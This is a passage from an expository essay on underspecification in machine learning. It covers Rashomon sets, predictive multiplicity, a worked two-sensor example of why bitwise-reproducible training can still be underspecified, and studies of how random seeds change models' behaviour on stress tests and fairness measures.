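D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares this kind of problem to a lack of identification. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine it. Early case counts do not identify D, but a study that followed patients and found that they stay infectious for five days would determine it. β would then have to be 0.4, and the peak 15%.

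Averaging the forecasts is a poor substitute for that missing information. The three peaks average about 15%, which happens to be close to the middle forecast but is badly wrong if either of the others is right. D'Amour makes the same objection to averaging contradictory models in general. Averaging makes predictions more stable and often improves held-out scores, but when the models vary a lot on a stress test, the average can do worse than the best of them.

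### Green and grue

The same gap appears in reasoning that involves no computer. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a puzzle about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. The gemologist would naturally conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a new word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before t, or if it is blue and was not examined before t, so an emerald doesn't have to change color to be grue.

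Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is both green and grue, so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after t will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

Now suppose a second gemologist takes the same notebook and repeats the first one's reasoning exactly. The second will reach the same conclusion as the first, whether the first started from "green" or "grue". This shows that the second gemologist repeated the reasoning correctly, which is worth knowing, but it adds no observations to the notebook. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires examining an emerald after t.

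Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. In a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a time, because a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. The two languages are symmetrical, so a rule about the form of definitions cannot pick out the right one. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many past predictions.

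When several functions fit the data equally well, something other than the data determines which one training selects. The architecture and the optimizer partly determine this, since they make some functions easier to reach than others. For this reason, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, treats the choice of optimizer as an implicit prior. It describes the loss in such problems as a broad, shallow basin in which many parameter settings are about equally good.

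The grue example can make the problem look contrived, since nobody seriously expects blue emeralds. The epidemic is a better example because a disease that lasts five days is no stranger than one that lasts ten, and a developer has no entrenched vocabulary to rely on.

### Overfitting, spurious features and random answers

Underspecification concerns models that have passed a held-out test, so it differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and fails that test. More data from the same distribution usually reduces overfitting, but another million strings on which counting and nesting agree would leave both rules in F*. Extra data reduces underspecification only if it includes inputs on which the candidate models disagree, as case counts from later in the epidemic would.

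A spurious feature can mislead a model even without underspecification. A feature is spurious if it predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues discuss skin-cancer photographs that contain surgical markings. Doctors are more likely to mark a mole that worries them, so ink predicts cancer in such photographs, including the held-out ones.

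Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best classifier that ignores ink is right 85% of the time and the best one that uses it is right 92%. If the developer treats gaps under one point as ties, every classifier in F* uses ink. New seeds will produce more classifiers that use ink, all of which will do badly in a clinic where nobody marks moles. This is a structural conflict between the held-out score and the behavior the developer wants. If a classifier that ignores ink can also reach 92%, there is no conflict, and F* contains both sorts. An arbitrary choice such as the seed then determines which sort the developer gets.

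The remedies also differ. In a structural conflict, the developer has to change the data, perhaps by adding photographs taken before anyone marked the mole, or accept a lower held-out score. With underspecification, the developer can keep the score and use a further test to choose a model from F*. A pipeline can have both problems, for example if every good model relies on ink to some extent but some rely on it much more.

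Randomness in a model's answers, such as from token sampling, does not involve a choice between models. A language model may answer "heads" to half of all requests for a coin toss, and that may be the correct fit to the data. Even if a model always gives the same answer, another model from the same training pipeline may always give a different one.

Measures of uncertainty may not distinguish a noisy question from one on which good models disagree. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) define uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction over all possible models, weighted by how probable the data make each one. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. To compare uncertainty with disagreement among good models, they first apply the same formula to the good models alone. If two good models both give heads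 a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. The result is the same if one model gives heads a probability of 100% and the other gives 0%, although only this second pair is a case of underspecification. They also offer a second measure, the variance of the prediction across good models, which is 0 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

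Statisticians met the problem earlier under another name. In 2001 Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe one event in different ways. A Rashomon set is the set of models in a given class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as

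R(ε) = {f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε},

where F is the class, L is the loss, Z is an example with its correct answer, and f_ref is the reference, which might be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses.

F* is close to a Rashomon set whose reference is the best model in the class, but it excludes models the pipeline could not return. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, use an even narrower "underspecification set", which contains only models whose differences in performance come from the seed. To explore it, they trained 1,000 small networks with the same settings, changing only the seed for the initial weights.

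Any such sample can miss members of F*. Even if ten seeds give models that agree, an eleventh seed or a different data order might give one that disagrees. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, raise this objection to sampling good models in general. For linear classifiers, they avoid it by searching the whole set with exact optimization.

Predictive multiplicity is their term for the case in which competing models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same example. They measure it in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline model with one competitor. Ambiguity is the share of examples whose prediction at least one competitor would change. Their smallest illustration has 100 examples in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers that are each as accurate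 as a linear classifier can be:

| Group | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Each model gets one group wrong, so each is 75% accurate. Any two models disagree on 50 examples, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, since every example's prediction depends on the choice of model. On a well-known set of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The ambiguity was higher, at 44%, because different competing models change the predictions for different people.

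Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the baseline's error rate. With two possible answers, two models can conflict only where one of them is wrong. If the baseline and a competitor are each wrong on 25% of examples and their errors don't overlap, they conflict on 50%, the maximum, as in the table.

The bound means that very accurate models can rarely disagree on the data where they are accurate. Two of the parentheses networks, each with at least 99% accuracy on the held-out test, can disagree on at most 2% of those strings. But the proof needs error rates for the strings being compared, and the held-out test doesn't measure the error rate on strings such as )(. Higher accuracy on the training distribution therefore limits predictive multiplicity there, but not underspecification elsewhere. D'Amour observes that the Rashomon problem might have been expected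 to shrink as models became more accurate, but it grew instead, because the gains came from increasingly complex model families with more ways to reach the same score.

Definitions of predictive multiplicity usually compare models on data like the training data. Marx and colleagues use the training examples, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a test set to decide which models count as equally good. Ganesh and colleagues propose a broader definition, in which two models exhibit multiplicity if they are within set tolerances on every performance measure the developer uses but differ by more than a set threshold on some other measure of behavior, such as fairness between groups or accuracy on a stress test. They consider the existence of many good models only a curiosity until the choice among them changes a real-world outcome. The size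 of F* matters under the same condition.

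## Why a repeatable run can still be underspecified

The argument for keeping the two properties apart has three premises:

1. Bitwise-reproducible training returns the same weights whenever its declared inputs are the same.
2. Whether a pipeline is underspecified depends on F*, the set of near-optimal models that it could return. The data, the objective, the architecture and the acceptance test determine which models belong to F*.
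3. Engineers make training repeatable by fixing the order of sums, the rounding and the way chips generate random numbers. None of this alters the data, the objective, the architecture or the acceptance test.

F* therefore has the same members after the engineers finish as before. Their work only settles which member a run with given inputs returns.

The claim about engineers has a small exception. The 8-bit arithmetic that Open-1B's developers adopted for speed also changed the model's final loss, so it probably changed F* too. But there is no reason to expect lower precision to make the good models agree on unfamiliar inputs. The premise about F* is easier to dispute because it depends on what a pipeline "could return".

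A similar distinction exists for ordinary software. A software specification can be a list of axioms, and a "model" is any mathematical structure that satisfies them. In *Structured Specifications and Implementation of Nondeterministic Data Types*, Walicki and Broy (1995) describe underspecification as a choice between models and nondeterminism as a choice within one model. One of their examples is an operation that returns some element of a set. A programmer can store the set as a list and return the first item. That program is deterministic, but for the set {3, 7} it returns 3 or 7, whichever comes first in the list. The axiom allows both because it requires only that the result belong to the set. Adding axioms leaves fewer models, but running the program again does not change what the axiom allows.

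### Two speed sensors

The same thing can happen in training without any random numbers. Suppose a vehicle has two speed sensors with readings x₁ and x₂, and a model estimates the true speed as

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂.

The training data has two rows. Both sensors read 10 when the true speed is 10, and both read 20 when it is 20. Since the sensors agree, the model's answer at speed v is (a + b)v, and its average squared error is

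250(a + b − 1)²,

where 250 is the average of 10² and 20². Every pair of weights with a + b = 1 has zero loss. Each of these pairs also gets a perfect score on a held-out test at new speeds, because the sensors agree there too.

The pair that training returns depends on the initial weights. The loss depends only on the sum a + b, so its gradient is the same for both weights, 500(a + b − 1). Each step of gradient descent therefore moves a and b by the same amount, and the difference a − b never changes. With a learning rate of 0.0005, a run that starts at (0, 0) goes to (0.25, 0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), and halves its remaining distance to (0.5, 0.5) at every step. The gradient is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so runs that start there do not move.

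Now suppose one sensor fails and reads 0 while the true speed is 10:

| Start (a, b) | Final weights | Answer, both sensors working | Answer, sensor 2 reads 0 | Answer, sensor 1 reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The starting point is set in a line of code and takes the place of s in T(D, L, s, e). Each run is easy to make bitwise reproducible because it does a few additions in a fixed order. A thousand runs from (0, 1) would all give models that output 0 when sensor 2 fails.

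*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why a − b stays constant and extends the result to linear models with any number of weights. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span. Here the inputs are (10, 10) and (20, 20), which both lie on the diagonal. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss weights closest to the start. According to *Direction Matters* (2020), training on random batches also never moves the weights at right angles to the data, so changing the order of the two rows would not change where the run ends.

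A procedure can be repeatable without learning anything from its data. Ahn, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Optimization*, note that a procedure that ignores its input and always returns the same answer is perfectly reproducible but useless. They therefore compare only procedures that are guaranteed to get close to the lowest loss. The run from (0, 1) reaches the lowest loss only because the developer happened to enter starting weights with zero loss, which the program returns unchanged.

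One more training row, in which sensor 1 reads 10 and sensor 2 reads 0 when the true speed is 10, removes the ambiguity. This row requires 10a = 10, so a = 1, and the older rows then require b = 0. Its input, (10, 0), is off the diagonal, so the gradients can now move the weights in any direction. With the same learning rate, runs from all three starts come within 0.01 of (1, 0) in a few hundred steps.

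The extra row makes the trained model rely only on sensor 1, so it outputs 0 if sensor 1 fails instead. A developer who wants correct answers for both failures needs a different architecture, because this one would need a = 1 and b = 1, and would then output 20 when both sensors work.

### The four cases

Training is not repeatable if the program picks its starting point at random, seeded by the computer's clock, and does not record the seed. Two runs with the same declared inputs might then start at (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.1). The answers below are for a true speed of 10 with sensor 2 reading 0.

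| | Sensors always agree in training: underspecified | With the extra row: not underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Start fixed at (0, 0): repeatable** | Every run ends at (0.5, 0.5) and answers 5 | Every run ends at the same bits, very near (1, 0), and answers 10 |
| **Start drawn from the clock: not repeatable** | One run ends at (0.8, 0.2) and answers 8, the other ends at (0.3, 0.7) and answers 3 | The runs end at slightly different weights near (1, 0), and both answer 10 |

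In the last case, the two runs' weights still differ after a thousand steps, but by less than one ten-millionth. A bit-identity check would fail, although no user of the model could notice the difference.

Ahn and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for convex losses, which have no separate dips where a run could get stuck. They consider two runs that start a small distance apart. If the loss is smooth but can be flat in some directions, as it is along the line a + b = 1, the runs can stay that far apart no matter how long they continue. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the effect of the different starting points shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

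Their results for rounding errors are similar. Let δ be the size of the error in each gradient, and suppose both runs get within ε of the lowest loss. In the worst case, the runs end roughly δ/ε apart if the loss has flat directions, but at most roughly δ apart if it curves everywhere. Since ε is usually small, the flat directions that leave a pipeline underspecified can also greatly amplify its nondeterminism.

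Making an underspecified pipeline repeatable can therefore remove a warning sign. A developer who sets the start of each run from the clock, then simulates a failed sensor, would get 8 one day and 3 the next, and would probably investigate. A fixed start gives 5 every time, and a stable number looks more trustworthy.

### What a pipeline "could return"

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of the models that a pipeline "could return". A pipeline with a fixed seed and deterministic arithmetic could return only one model, so F* seems to have a single member and repeatability seems to have removed underspecification.

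*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions of the set of good models, and only the second depends on how the program trains. The first is the Rashomon set, which in the sensor example includes the whole line a + b = 1. The second applies to a randomized training procedure, where the developer trains m models and keeps those with low enough loss. If the procedure always starts at (0, 0), this second set consists of m copies of (0.5, 0.5), which never disagree.

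Repeating a bitwise-reproducible run only produces copies of one model, which are a poor sample of the set of good models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues study such sets to anticipate which predictions will flip when a company retrains its model on newer data. If they used identical copies instead, they would expect no predictions to flip. Marx and colleagues avoid this problem by defining predictive multiplicity as a property of the prediction problem, regardless of how the model is trained.

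The literal reading also fits badly with D'Amour and colleagues' own examples, one of which is predicting the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. The researchers built 1,000 predictors with different representatives, using data from the UK Biobank, a large health database. All of them did about equally well on held-out people from the mostly British training population. Their accuracy varied far more on people outside that population, and it was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the first group (the rank correlation was 0.135).

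One of the 1,000 predictors used the representatives that a popular genetics program picks by a standard rule. A pipeline built on that rule alone could return only this predictor, so it would not be underspecified if the definition were read literally. But the predictor did no better than the others outside the training population, and this could not be predicted from its held-out score. To suit the definition's purpose, "could return" should cover the results of every choice that the requirements leave open, including seeds, starting points and rules of thumb.

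F* depends on what the developer counts as part of the pipeline. If everything is held fixed, F* has only one member. But this is true of every deterministic program, including one that returns hard-coded weights, so under that definition, whether a pipeline is underspecified no longer indicates anything about how the model will behave.

George, Needell and Ustun (2025) add in *Observational Multiplicity* that the data still depend on chance even when the selection procedure is fixed. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan may default, and the dataset records only what happened. In their illustration, ten points each have an 80% chance of belonging to the class on their side. Redrawing the labels three times gave three different linear classifiers, and four of the points changed sides between draws. A deterministic pipeline would turn each set of labels into exactly one classifier.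 This is a broader problem than underspecification, which can occur even with the data held constant. But George and colleagues also ask whether a selection procedure resolves the multiplicity or merely hides it, and the same question applies to a fixed seed.

### Writing the seed into the specification

A developer could respond by making the seed a requirement. If the specification calls for the model trained with seed 42, a model trained with seed 43 does not meet it, however well it scores. This is reasonable, since declaring the seed with the other inputs lets two parties agree on which weights they are discussing, and the seed is needed to rebuild the model anyway.

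A seed can also record the result of a test. Suppose a developer runs the sensor program from all three starts, simulates the failure of sensor 2 and keeps (1, 0). Writing "start at (1, 0)" in the specification then preserves that result. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), a paper on language-processing research, makes a similar recommendation. It argues that researchers should optimize the seed like any other setting, because a single arbitrary seed tends to understate what an architecture can do. But optimizing for the ordinary held-out score would not help here, since all three starts score perfectly. The choice of start is informative only because of the failure test, which the developer could have applied to a model from any start.

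Without such a test, a seed identifies a model but gives no description of how it behaves. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make for their known effects, such as a penalty meant to make a model fairer, from choices they make by convention and choices that are arbitrary. They count the seed as arbitrary because its relation to the final model is indeterminate and developers usually judge its effect only after training. With two weights, a careful reader could work out in advance that starting at (0, 1) amounts to trusting only sensor 2, but nobody can work out from a seed such as 42 how a network with a billion weights will behave.

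*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) describes a small program that simulates a random walk, moving one step up or down at a time. Setting the seed makes the output repeatable. With seed 439, the program takes ten steps up in a row, which happens with only about one seed in a thousand. The output is a valid random walk that anyone can reproduce, but someone who saw only this run would badly misunderstand the program. The article recommends repeating simulations with several seeds to check that the conclusions do not depend on one.

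The choice of seed can also matter to individuals. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes two people in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The training process classified one with confidence, but the prediction for the other was like a coin flip that depended on the seed. Specifying the seed would make that person's result the same every time, but would not give a reason for it.

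Some researchers define stability across all seeds, so a single run cannot have it. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) defines an algorithm as stable on a given dataset if its predictions vary little enough when only the seed changes. The paper shows that bagging, which averages many models trained on random resamples of the data, can make any algorithm with bounded predictions stable.

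This improves on fixing one seed, but the sensor example is still underspecified. If the random starts are centered on (0, 0), the average of many runs is close to (0.5, 0.5) whatever the seed, and the model predicts about 5 when sensor 2 fails. If the starts are centered on (1, 0), the average is close to (1, 0) and the prediction is about 10. Both pipelines are stable and fit the training data equally well. As in the epidemic example, the prediction depends on where the developer chose to start.

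### The optimizer's implicit preference

One objection is that training uses more than the data. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent finds the zero-loss weights closest to zero. On the line a + b = 1, these are (0.5, 0.5), where a² + b² is 0.5, compared with 1 at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because it isn't part of the objective. If every run from zero follows this rule, perhaps the rule is part of the specification.

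This proposal is stronger than the one about seeds, because a developer can state the rule before training. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the rule holds for gradient descent on linear models at any learning rate or batch size, as long as the run reaches zero loss. The rule can also give sensible results. For example, if either sensor might fail, (0.5, 0.5) is the pair on the line with the smallest worst-case error, 5 instead of 10.

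Optimizers can also have useful tendencies in real networks. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Zeros had a red patch in the corner, and ones and twos had a green patch, so the network could use either the digit or the color. When the colors were swapped in the test images, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, got 66.6% right. One trained with Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, got 86% right. Vasudeva and colleagues do not conclude that Adam is always better, since a tendency toward simple solutions can help on data like the training data.

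Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers should design optimizers to produce solutions with chosen properties, not just to train quickly. In one of their experiments, small networks learned three tasks in a row, and those trained with the Shampoo optimizer kept more of what they had learned on the earlier tasks than those trained with two more common optimizers. So a developer who picks an optimizer for a known tendency narrows the set of models that training is likely to return.

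A developer can also make the preference explicit. In the sensor example, adding the penalty a² + b² to the average squared error gives the objective a single lowest point, at about (0.499, 0.499), and training reaches it from every starting point. The pipeline is then no longer underspecified, because the objective has changed. But the model answers 4.99 when sensor 2 fails, so the penalty selects the wrong solution if the developer needed the answer 10.

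If the preference stays implicit, it can depend on details that have nothing to do with the problem. Suppose that sensor 2 reports in meters per second while sensor 1 and the target stay in kilometers per hour. The readings carry the same information, but sensor 2's numbers are now 3.6 times smaller, so zero loss requires a + b/3.6 = 1. The point on that line closest to (0, 0) is about (0.93, 0.26). When sensor 2 fails at 10 kilometers per hour, the model predicts 9.3 instead of 5. If sensor 1 reports in meters per second instead of sensor 2, the model predicts 0.7. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) analyzes the general case, where the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on how the developer parametrizes the model.

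The optimizer also matters in this example. Vasudeva and colleagues analyze a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. With sensor 2 in meters per second, small steps of this kind from (0, 0) end near (0.78, 0.78), so the answer is 7.8, while gradient descent gives 9.3. Gunasekar and colleagues show that for some methods related to gradient descent, the learning rate also changes which zero-loss solution a linear model reaches. With the extra training row, the answer is 10 for either optimizer and in either unit.

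The solution that gradient descent prefers also depends on the seed. Gradient descent ends close to where it starts, and networks usually start from random weights because identical units in a layer would receive identical updates and stay identical. D'Amour and colleagues analyze a network whose first layer stays at random values while the second layer starts at zero and learns. In every run, training finds the smallest second-layer weights that fit the data exactly. Two networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable errors on data like the training data, but for either one, some small shift of the inputs triples its error and barely affects the other's.

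For ordinary networks, it may be impossible to write down the rule that determines which solution gradient descent reaches. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) study a single unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that when the loss is the squared error, no explicit function of the weights exactly captures this rule. An approximate description is possible for one unit, but in general they find a similar obstacle for networks with one hidden layer. A developer can still train such a network and test what it does, but cannot cite the optimizer's preference as a requirement the network was built to meet.

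## How differently models trained with different seeds behave

D'Amour and colleagues use a three-step protocol to produce sibling models and compare them:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only a choice that no requirement fixes, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that the models' held-out scores are nearly equal.
3. Compare the models on stress tests.

Stress-test scores always differ somewhat between models, because every test has a limited number of examples. D'Amour and colleagues therefore examine the differences in three ways. They compare the size of the differences with the spread of the held-out scores or with the gaps between architectures. They check whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores, because then a developer could pick the models with slightly better held-out scores. They also look for evidence that the differences are systematic, meaning that some models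 handle the unfamiliar inputs better and their higher scores aren't due to chance on a few examples.

Because a few seeds can miss members of F*, a small spread does not rule out underspecification.

### Images, eye scans and gender stereotypes

In their 2020 study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection, changing both the seed and the distribution of the new weights' starting values. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

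| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Across the 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds, the spread in accuracy on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on held-out images. Changing the brightness adds little spread for either ResNet-50 or BiT. Held-out accuracy did not clearly predict accuracy on the damaged images. BiT is the better example because its copies still differ while remaining fairly accurate on the damaged images. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 do badly on pixelated images, so arguably nobody would use them there.

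The copies' accuracies vary little on ObjectNet, so D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the spread. They calculated how much the accuracies would vary if the same errors were distributed among the copies at random. ResNet-50's spread was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.002), as was BiT's, so some copies were better than others on these unfamiliar images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT).

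D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using scans from four types of camera, and tested them on a fifth type. The copies varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was too large to be explained by the smaller number of scans from the new camera (287 against 3,712). For two of the copies, they also compared the predicted risk with the actual rate of disease. The two copies matched closely on the four familiar cameras, but on the fifth, the same risk score corresponded to a different rate of disease for each copy.

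The evidence from ten skin-condition classifiers trained with different seeds is weaker. Their accuracy on one skin type varied more than expected by chance (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues tested several skin types and describe the analysis as exploratory.

They also studied BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for stereotypes, they compared a model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each profession. If gender had no effect on a model's ratings, there would be no correlation. The correlations ranged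 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although the models did about equally well on the task.

In a second task, the model had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed affected this correlation about as much as changing the type of model. The more accurate models were not noticeably more or less stereotyped. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other, which suggests that some of the difference was present before fine-tuning.

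Held-out accuracy did sometimes predict performance on stress tests. In a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models with higher held-out accuracy also tended to do better on misspelled input, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. For most of the other stress tests in that task, the correlation was close to zero.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the architecture or the training method. But most studies of BERT used the single version that its developers had published. To address this, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions that differ in their initial weights and data order, along with a statistical method for estimating how much a finding depends on the pretraining seed.

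### Six seeds of a speech model

A clear recent example comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) studied Granite-Speech-2B, which consists of an audio encoder, a language model that writes the transcript, and a projector that condenses the audio into tokens for the language model. Starting from the released model, they fine-tuned the projector and some small add-on weights in the language model on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Six of their runs differed only in the seed.

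The standard measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The model with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who chose by held-out score would have picked the worst of the six for Common Voice speakers. When a version of the model four times as large was trained with three seeds, the error rates differed by up to 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

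Common Voice is also harder than LibriSpeech, and spreads usually grow with the error rate. Ginjala and colleagues therefore divided each standard deviation by the average error rate on the same recordings. The result was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty explains part of the increase, but most of it appears only when the type of recording changes.

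The study mainly concerns how well the model serves different groups of speakers. Another test set, Fair-Speech, is labeled by characteristics such as ethnicity, age and gender. The error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. Researchers usually train one model and estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test recordings. This gave an interval of only 1.76 points because it ignores the variation between training runs.

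Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the projector compresses the audio, training models with three seeds at three compression levels. They measured the ethnicity gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap, and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, however, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation.

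A gap between groups can also change because a model is worse for everyone. After the researchers controlled for the overall error rate, 81% of the variation between seeds remained for the ethnicity gap, but only 4% remained for a ratio comparing the best- and worst-served accents on Common Voice. That ratio showed the largest seed effect in the study, but Ginjala and colleagues do not rely on it because it mostly tracks overall accuracy.

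All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the data order and dropout. When dropout was switched off for four of the seeds, 78% of the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap remained, so data order is probably the main source of the variation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) found the same in small classifiers. The fairness gap varied about as much when only the data order changed as when the initial weights changed too, while overall performance hardly moved. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues attribute this to under-represented groups, whose predictions flip more easily, and to the last few updates, which have the most influence on the gap. They could widen or narrow the gap almost at will by choosing the order of the data for a single pass at the end of training. In image generators, however, data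 order was the smallest of the three sources of variation.

In the speech study, Ginjala and colleagues did not force the GPU to use deterministic routines, so some of the difference between two seeds could come from the order in which the GPU added numbers. For this reason, they do not claim that data order is the sole cause. Nondeterminism is unlikely to explain much of the 8.57-point spread, since same-seed reruns of image generators changed their scores very little. Rerunning the speech model several times with the same seed would show how much it contributes.

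The seed's effect was weaker when the experiment was repeated with 960 hours of audio, which included more difficult LibriSpeech recordings. With 460 hours, the seed had caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, and with 960 hours it did so in only 6. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the change, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the seed's effect. However, a direct attempt to separate the amount of data from its variety was inconclusive. Training for three passes over the data instead of one also increased the seed's effect.

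The experiment covers only English, one family of models, and fine-tuning from a shared starting point. Ginjala and colleagues expect the shared start to reduce the variation, so models trained from scratch might differ more.

### The argument that the variation is harmless

A higher test score for one seed does not by itself show that its model is better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the difference between seeds in ordinary training is noise from the test set. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.4%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

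Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Picking a seed for its high test score would therefore have barely improved results on new photographs.

The explanation is that the networks make nearly independent errors. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of its error rate on n test images is

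(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For CIFAR-10, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess implies that if the runs were tested on an unlimited supply of similar photographs, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Jordan found a similar figure on ImageNet.

The networks are equally accurate on average, but they make different mistakes, which add up to the same total. For example, 36.2% of the networks labeled one test image correctly, and 60.7% labeled another correctly. About 21.8% labeled both correctly, close to the 22.0% expected if the two outcomes were independent.

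Jordan also reports two exceptions. The first is unstable training. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT gave true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times the figure for the smaller version. The second is off-distribution inputs. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual validation images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Jordan calls the cause unknown, but underspecification predicts this pattern because the held-out test constrains the runs on photographs but not on drawings. Jordan therefore agrees with D'Amour and colleagues about the measurements, though they emphasize different parts of them.

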